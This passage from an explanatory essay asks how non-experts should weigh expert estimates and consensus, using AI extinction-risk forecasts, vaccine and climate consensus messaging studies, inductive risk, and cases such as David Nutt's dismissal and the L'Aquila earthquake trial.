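In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. A non-expert can't defer completely to both groups. Roussos concedes that his own model, which is based on deference, can't resolve such disagreements.

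Elga's horse-race example suggests deciding how much to trust each group before looking at its answer. The two groups were almost equally accurate on the questions that had answers by 2025, so equal weights are a reasonable start. Averaging their log odds gives about 1.1%. A reader who gives the superforecasters twice the weight of the specialists gets 0.8%, and one who does the opposite gets 1.5%. The groups' estimates differ by a factor of eight, but these two readers' estimates differ only by a factor of two. If a reader thinks that one group understands the danger and the other doesn't, but has no idea which, the ordinary mean of 1.7% is more appropriate.

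The gap between the two groups is also evidence of how large their errors are. In log odds, the groups are 2.1 units apart. If each had an independent error of 1, a gap that large would occur only about 14% of the time, so an error of about 1.5 for each is more plausible. With errors of that size, combining Maya's original 0.1% with both groups' estimates gives about 0.6%. But the gap reflects only errors that the groups don't share. If Maya thinks both groups could also be wrong by 2 units in the same direction because they relied on the same arguments, her estimate falls to about 0.3%.

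### Are the numbers too poor to use?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use such estimates at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones and the laws of physics. For extinction caused by AI there are no similar past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters must rely on their own judgement. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that the tournament's participants gave, they found much the same speculation that ordinary people engage in.

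They also argue that a good record on other questions doesn't show that such a forecaster is reliable here. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show, on a standard scoring rule, that the forecaster without this limit is better. So a forecaster could overestimate every remote danger without anybody noticing.

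This result depends on rare events being a small part of the test. If the second forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated one-in-a-million dangers, that estimate would imply that about three of them should happen, with only a 5% chance of none. Someone could run a test like this with industrial accidents, but it wouldn't show how good the forecaster was at estimating the risk from AI, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's more important point.

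Some people who give these numbers hardly defend them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton recently put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected other estimates, from Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

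Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also about legitimacy. They believe a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it owes them an explanation, and "a forecaster said 3%" is not one, even if the forecaster is right.

Grace's defence of the AI Impacts survey applies here too, since a government that rushes or regulates a technology is already acting on a guess about its effects, even if nobody has stated the probabilities. Her other point, that the survey refuted the idea that nobody in AI worries about extinction, holds even if the estimates are poor, because it requires only an honest report of what researchers think.

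In terms of the formula, Narayanan and Kapoor give the panel such a large error that its weight is close to zero. A reader who agrees with them will stay at their own prior, but that prior has no better foundation than the survey. A commenter on their essay noticed a related difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk. Their answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a respectable principle about who has to justify a policy, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

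*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who consistently predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of progress can be useful. The argument is less convincing for extinction, because people's accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-run risk.

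### When a small probability is enough

A non-expert can discount an estimate heavily and still have good reason to act on it. Suppose engineers say that a dam above a town of 10,000 people has a 5% chance of collapsing this year and killing everyone, and the town council discounts this to 0.3%. The expected number of deaths is still 30. If lowering the reservoir would remove the danger and cost $20 million, that is about $670,000 per life saved, far less than the $10 million or so that American regulators often accept. Even at 0.03%, the precaution would be worth the cost. At one in a million, it would cost $2 billion per life saved, and the council would do better to spend the money on something else.

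A 0.3% chance of killing all eight billion people alive means 24 million expected deaths. A $10 billion research programme that reduced this risk by one-hundredth would save 240,000 lives on average, at about $42,000 each. But the one-hundredth is also a guess, and nobody surveyed the experts about it. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that judging a policy requires an estimate of what it will change, which the probability of doom doesn't provide. A programme equally likely to raise or lower the risk by one-hundredth would save nobody on average, however high the risk was.

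Narayanan and Kapoor fear that even a 1% risk would commit governments to drastic measures such as stopping AI development. The probability alone doesn't commit them to this, because stopping would also sacrifice any lives AI might save, for instance through new medicines. A discounted estimate best supports precautions that have small downsides and are easy to reverse, since these would still be worthwhile if the true risk were several times smaller.

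Some critics compare acting on a small chance of catastrophe to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison doesn't fit a 1% risk, since people sensibly insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. But it does fit arguments that rely on the number of people who might ever live. If 10 quadrillion future lives are at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them means 10,000 expected deaths. But nobody can tell one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, which would mean only 10 expected deaths. The precaution might also have a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing the catastrophe. And anyone could justify more money for a cause by assuming a larger number of future people.

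Uncertainty can also make a tiny risk look large. With an error of 3 for the panel, Maya's new estimate of 0.3% is the middle of a range. If she averages over all the probabilities she considers possible, as she should when calculating expected deaths, she gets about 1.2%, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. Suppose somebody else thinks a danger is about one in a billion but, wanting to be modest, chooses a spread of 10. The average is then about 2%, whereas with a spread of 5 it would be less than 0.01%. The danger is the same in both cases, so the 2% comes almost entirely from the shape of a bell curve far from its centre, where this person has no evidence.

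## Why do expert agreement and policy part ways?

Even if engineers agree that a dam is dangerous, the reservoir behind it may stay full. Residents of the town below may not have heard the engineers' opinion, which is the only case in which repeating it would help. They may have heard it but think the engineers are wrong. They may accept the danger because the reservoir waters their farms. Or they may want to lower the water but have no power to do it, because an electricity company owns the dam.

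### When people don't know what experts think

News reports seldom mention how much experts agree. The political scientist Eric Merkley examined nearly 300,000 American news articles and transcripts, dating back to 1980, on ten issues where experts clearly agree. According to The Journalist's Resource, he found that only a tiny fraction of them mentioned the consensus.

In the Czech experiment that Vickers cited, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues tested what happens when people learn how many doctors trust COVID-19 vaccines (*Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2022). About 90% of the doctors they surveyed trusted the vaccines and wanted to be vaccinated themselves, although many people assumed only half did. In March 2021 the researchers showed three charts of the doctors' answers to a random half of a broadly representative sample of 2,101 adults.

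By July, when any Czech adult could get a vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about 4 percentage points more likely to have had one (3.5 or 4.4 points, depending on the analysis). The gap remained at the end of November, almost nine months after they saw the charts. Since 70–75% of people who hadn't seen the charts got vaccinated, the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by about a seventh. Checks against official vaccination certificates suggested that people were telling the truth about being vaccinated.

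Two weeks later, people who had seen the charts estimated the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines at only about 5 percentage points higher than the other group did, so many had apparently forgotten the figure or doubted it. They had some reason for doubt, because only 24% of the doctors contacted had replied to the survey. But 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated, which suggests that the survey was about right.

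Other experiments have been less encouraging. In studies from December 2021, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that people who thought experts agreed were more likely to support vaccination, but found no evidence that the belief caused the support. By then vaccines had been widely available for months, so the remaining sceptics may have been harder to persuade than the Czechs who saw the charts in March.

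The largest test for climate change is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 10,527 people online and told some of them that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The effects below are differences from a control group, divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. The last column converts each effect into the approximate chance that a random person who read the message would score higher than a random person who didn't, so 50% would mean no effect.

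| Outcome | Effect | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 53% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 51.4% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 50.6% |

The message corrected people's estimates of the consensus but had little effect on anything else, and its effect on support for action was too small to distinguish from zero. Adding that 88% of surveyed climate experts call climate change a crisis made no further difference to support. The message did not backfire among right-leaning people or those who distrusted climate scientists. They corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because their estimates had started lower.

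In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed that perceived consensus is a "gateway belief", which changes people's other beliefs about climate change and, through them, their support for action. The legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalysed their experiment in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*. People who read a consensus message gave estimates of scientific agreement 12.8 points higher than the control group did. On a 100-point scale, the two groups differed by only 1.3 points in their belief in climate change and 2.5 points in their support for action, and chance could easily explain both differences. Kahan argued that the original analysis had relied on correlations between people's beliefs and their support, which would exist whether or not the message had any effect.

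In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that the message directly influenced key beliefs and indirectly raised support for action, and they reported a large replication. An indirect effect can be real but too small for a direct comparison to detect. Still, a campaigner for a carbon tax needs a noticeable rise in support, and the 27-country study, which van der Linden co-authored, found no sign of one after a single message.

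The Czech charts probably worked better because vaccination is one person's decision about their own health, and people know most of what they need to make it once they learn that nearly all doctors want the vaccine for themselves. Climate policy also requires people to decide who should pay to stop the warming, even after they learn that humans are causing it.

### When people know and disagree

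Experts and the public can also differ widely on whether something is safe or worth having. *Expert Disagreement* takes the American figures below from a 2015 Pew Research Center study. The figures on artificial intelligence are from O'Donovan and colleagues, who compared their survey of AI researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public.

| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified food is safe to eat | 88% | 37% |
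| Food grown with pesticides is safe to eat | 68% | 28% |
| The United States should build more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% |
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

Not all of these gaps are disagreements with a known consensus. In the same Pew study, about two-thirds of the public thought scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of genetically modified crops, so many people may not have realised how strongly scientists agreed. The scientists surveyed came from every field, and most had presumably never studied food safety. The question about nuclear plants also concerns policy rather than fact.

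The public and the researchers disagreed much more about AI's benefits than about its harms. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime as harms AI might cause. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from many countries and answered a year later, but the researchers in Britain gave similar answers to the others. Researchers may see benefits that other people haven't noticed, but they are also more likely to receive them. A call-centre worker who expects to lose their job to AI can accept every technical claim the researchers make and still think the risks outweigh the benefits.

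The psychologist Paul Slovic found that experts and the public often mean different things by "risk". His *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Fifteen professional risk assessors ranked nuclear power 20th, while two groups of laypeople, university students and members of the League of Women Voters, ranked it first. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year.

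The laypeople thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but they also thought it might one day cause a disaster. In further studies, Slovic and his colleagues found that people rated a danger as riskier if they dreaded it, had no control over it, thought it might kill many people at once, or saw its harms fall on people who got none of its benefits. Unfamiliar dangers with delayed effects also worried them more.

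People can reasonably object more to one risk than to another with the same expected number of deaths. For example, one factory might have an accident every year that kills one well-paid volunteer, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 neighbours who never agreed to live beside it. Both cause one expected death a year. Someone who objects more to the second factory has not made an arithmetic mistake, and an expert on factory accidents has no special authority to overrule them.

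But dread can also come from false beliefs. A person who fears genetically modified food because they think it will alter their own genes is wrong. If they would still be afraid after learning the facts, the disagreement is probably about values.

People also choose which experts to believe. *Expert Disagreement* cites the 2017 March for Science, where many in the crowds accused the Trump administration of ignoring scientists on climate change. The crowds were not marching for genetically modified food, pesticides or nuclear power, although most scientists supported those too.

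### How sure is sure enough?

Values affect scientific advice before anyone proposes a policy. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. An inspector should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

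Decision theory makes the point precisely. Let p be the probability that a product is dangerous. Calling it safe has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed danger, and calling it dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The inspector should call it safe only if p is below this threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

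An inspector who thinks a product might be faulty has to weigh the harm of selling a bad one against the waste of rejecting a good one. If selling a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the inspector should reject the drug when the chance that it is poisonous is above 0.1%. For buckles, where selling faulty ones might be only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, the threshold is 20%. A 5% chance of a fault is therefore enough to reject the drug but not the buckles. Similarly, two toxicologists can agree that a pesticide has a 1% chance of causing cancer but disagree about whether to call it safe, because they differ on how bad each mistake would be.

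The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) objected that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is not a scientist's job. On this view, the toxicologists should report the 1% and let a regulator choose the threshold. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%. That doesn't seem to follow, since a rough estimate can be useful without anyone fully accepting it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's argument had flaws but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

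A stronger reply is that scientists have already made many such choices by the time they can calculate a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives the example of a 1978 Dow Chemical study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in rats. Pathologists classified the same slides of female rats' livers for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and found different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists could not agree about all the slides, so they voted and reported a "consensus" whenever at least four agreed.

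A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as harmless will miss some cancers, which may expose the public to more dioxin. Counting them all as cancer will raise false alarms, which may cost industry money for nothing. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have removed the problem, because pathologists could still have recognized the rats on higher doses by their other liver damage, and those rats had most of the doubtful growths.

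Pathologists could report the doubtful growths separately and leave the decision to regulators. This would help, but a study involves too many choices to pass them all on. Researchers must also decide how large a difference between groups to treat as real. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and reducing both errors requires a better study. Dow's study had 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. According to Douglas, an ordinary two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

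Dressel questions whether inductive risk rules out value-free science even in principle. Even if such science is possible, real panels have limited time and data, so a reader told that experts consider something "safe" should ask how large a chance of harm those experts were willing to ignore.

### Describing the options or arguing for one

Once scientists have reached a conclusion, they must decide what to do with it. Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, argues that they can choose whether and how to take part in politics, and he describes four roles. A "pure scientist" does research and stays out of policy. A "science arbiter" answers decision-makers' factual questions. An "issue advocate" argues for a particular choice. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" explains the choices and what each would probably do.

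If a town asked about a dangerous dam, an arbiter would estimate the chance of collapse. A broker would add that the town could lower the water, strengthen the wall, move people away or accept the risk, and would give the cost of each. An advocate would tell the town to lower the water. Pielke thinks advocacy is essential to democracy and objects only to "stealth" advocates, who present their own preference as if science required it. He also thinks committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals, because everyone has biases.

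4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* criticises this scheme, using the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view that all analysis serves somebody's interests. It argues instead for "thoughtful partisans", who admit whose side they are on but try to help solve a shared problem. Even a broker has to decide which options to list, so nobody can be completely neutral. But a town can still choose for itself more easily when it hears four options than when it hears one.

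David Nutt, a British psychiatrist and drug researcher, lost his position as a government adviser in a dispute about what that role allowed. In 2007 he and his colleagues published a ranking of 20 drugs by harm, based on experts' scores for physical damage, dependence and effects on society. Alcohol came fifth and tobacco ninth, ahead of cannabis (11th), LSD (14th) and ecstasy (18th). Nutt became chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advised the government to keep cannabis in Class C, the lowest legal category, and to move ecstasy from Class A to Class B. The government moved cannabis to Class B and kept ecstasy in Class A. In October 2009, after Nutt had publicly criticised the decision on cannabis, the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, saying he could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Several members of the council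 resigned in protest.

Johnson accused Nutt of acting as an advocate when the government wanted an arbiter. But the council's legal duties included recommending what to do about drugs, so the government had asked for policy advice and had little reason to object when it received some. Ministers had a better argument when they said that the effects of stronger cannabis on young people's mental health were uncertain and that it was wiser to be cautious. This is an argument from inductive risk, and a panel of pharmacologists cannot refute it with data alone. It would have been more convincing if ministers had shown the same caution about alcohol.

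Nutt's rankings also contain value judgements. In a second ranking, published in 2010, he and his colleagues scored the overall harm of each drug in Britain out of 100, and alcohol came first:

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

The experts had to decide how much harm to others should count compared with harm to users. If harm to others counted only a quarter as much, crack would score about 41, heroin 39 and alcohol 38. Alcohol's score also reflects how many people drink, so the ranking doesn't mean that a glass of wine is more dangerous than a dose of heroin. These choices are defensible, but toxicologists have no more right to make them than anyone else.

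Small earthquakes had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when a government commission on major risks met there on 31 March 2009. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national Civil Protection Department, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives said some victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurance, instead of spending the night outside as local families traditionally did after a tremor.

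The claim about energy was wrong. A magnitude 4 tremor releases only about 1/2,800 of the energy of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake, so even hundreds of them make little difference. At the meeting itself, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said a major earthquake was unlikely but nobody could rule it out. Most seismologists would have agreed, since nearly all such swarms of tremors end without disaster.

In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused the experts of assessing the risk carelessly and reassuring people without good reason, but many scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

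The judgment that a major earthquake was unlikely could have justified different choices for different people. If the chance that week was 1 in 1,000, it could have been reasonable for the mayor not to evacuate a city of 70,000 and for a family in an old stone house to sleep in the car. An honest broker would have told residents about both options. But the authorities wanted to reassure the public. In a phone call that police recorded, the head of the Civil Protection Department had described the planned meeting as a media operation for that purpose.

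### When interests or institutions block action

Governments may fail to act even when experts and the public agree. One reason is that the costs of a policy often fall on a few people who will fight it, while the benefits go to many who barely notice. If a safety rule is worth £2 to each of 50 million people and costs one company £60 million, it produces £100 million of benefits, but the company has a much stronger incentive to lobby than anyone who would gain £2. Similarly, a country that spends $1 billion on cutting emissions and prevents $10 billion of damage worldwide loses $800 million overall if only $200 million (2%) of that damage would have been its own. Every country might therefore accept the science and still wait for the others to act. Governments also help to write some of the advice they receive, including the IPCC summaries they approve.

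Foreign policy experts expect such obstacles to hold back the regulation of artificial intelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed them between April and June 2026 about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80% of respondents rated the likely coherence of international AI rules below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the median rating was 29. Respondents disagreed about how many countries and companies would be able to build the most advanced AI, with 54% expecting dozens and the rest only two or three.

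These are the views of CFR's members and partner institutes, not of AI researchers. Only 237 of the 362 responses covered every section. Of the 232 people who described their work, 17% were in AI or computer science, and 84% lived in North America. Answers to at least one question differed widely by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting advanced AI to stay in a few hands, compared with 32% of those 65 or over.

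Some of the published conclusions go further than the survey questions did. Brandt and Segal write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 70% of respondents called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. But in the questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked what effect each of seven events, including an accident, would have if it happened. More than 70% thought an accident would make the rules more coherent, which doesn't show that they thought it a likelier trigger than the others. Similarly, the finding that only 5% think domestic institutions are keeping pace with AI comes from a question about how well those institutions will have kept pace by 2035.

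In a separate survey in March 2026, which Brandt and Segal cite, 74% of Americans said their government was not doing enough to regulate AI. So lack of public support does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least in the United States. The CFR respondents' worries included "regulatory capture", in which companies gain influence over the officials meant to control them. A forecast that governments will fail to agree on rules could discourage them from trying, but it is not an argument that they should stop.

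The questionnaire asked what respondents expected to happen, not which policies they favoured. Policy preferences would have been weaker evidence, because a preference combines a judgement about the facts with values and guesses about how companies, voters and other governments will react. Experts on a risk usually know more than other people about only some of these things. Preferences are also harder to test than forecasts, because observers can check whether a forecast came true but seldom find out what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted.

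Experts' policy preferences can also be weak evidence about the facts. A warning from an accurate panel of toxicologists could raise a listener's estimate of the probability that a chemical is dangerous from 10% to 69%. Suppose instead that the panel only says whether it wants a ban, and some members would like to ban most chemicals anyway. If the panel would support a ban on 85% of dangerous chemicals and 45% of safe ones, its support should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to only about 17%.

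An expert's preference is better evidence when it is unexpected, like a warning about a product from its own makers. *Expert Disagreement* therefore advises anyone trying to convince sceptics to find an expert who usually leans the other way.
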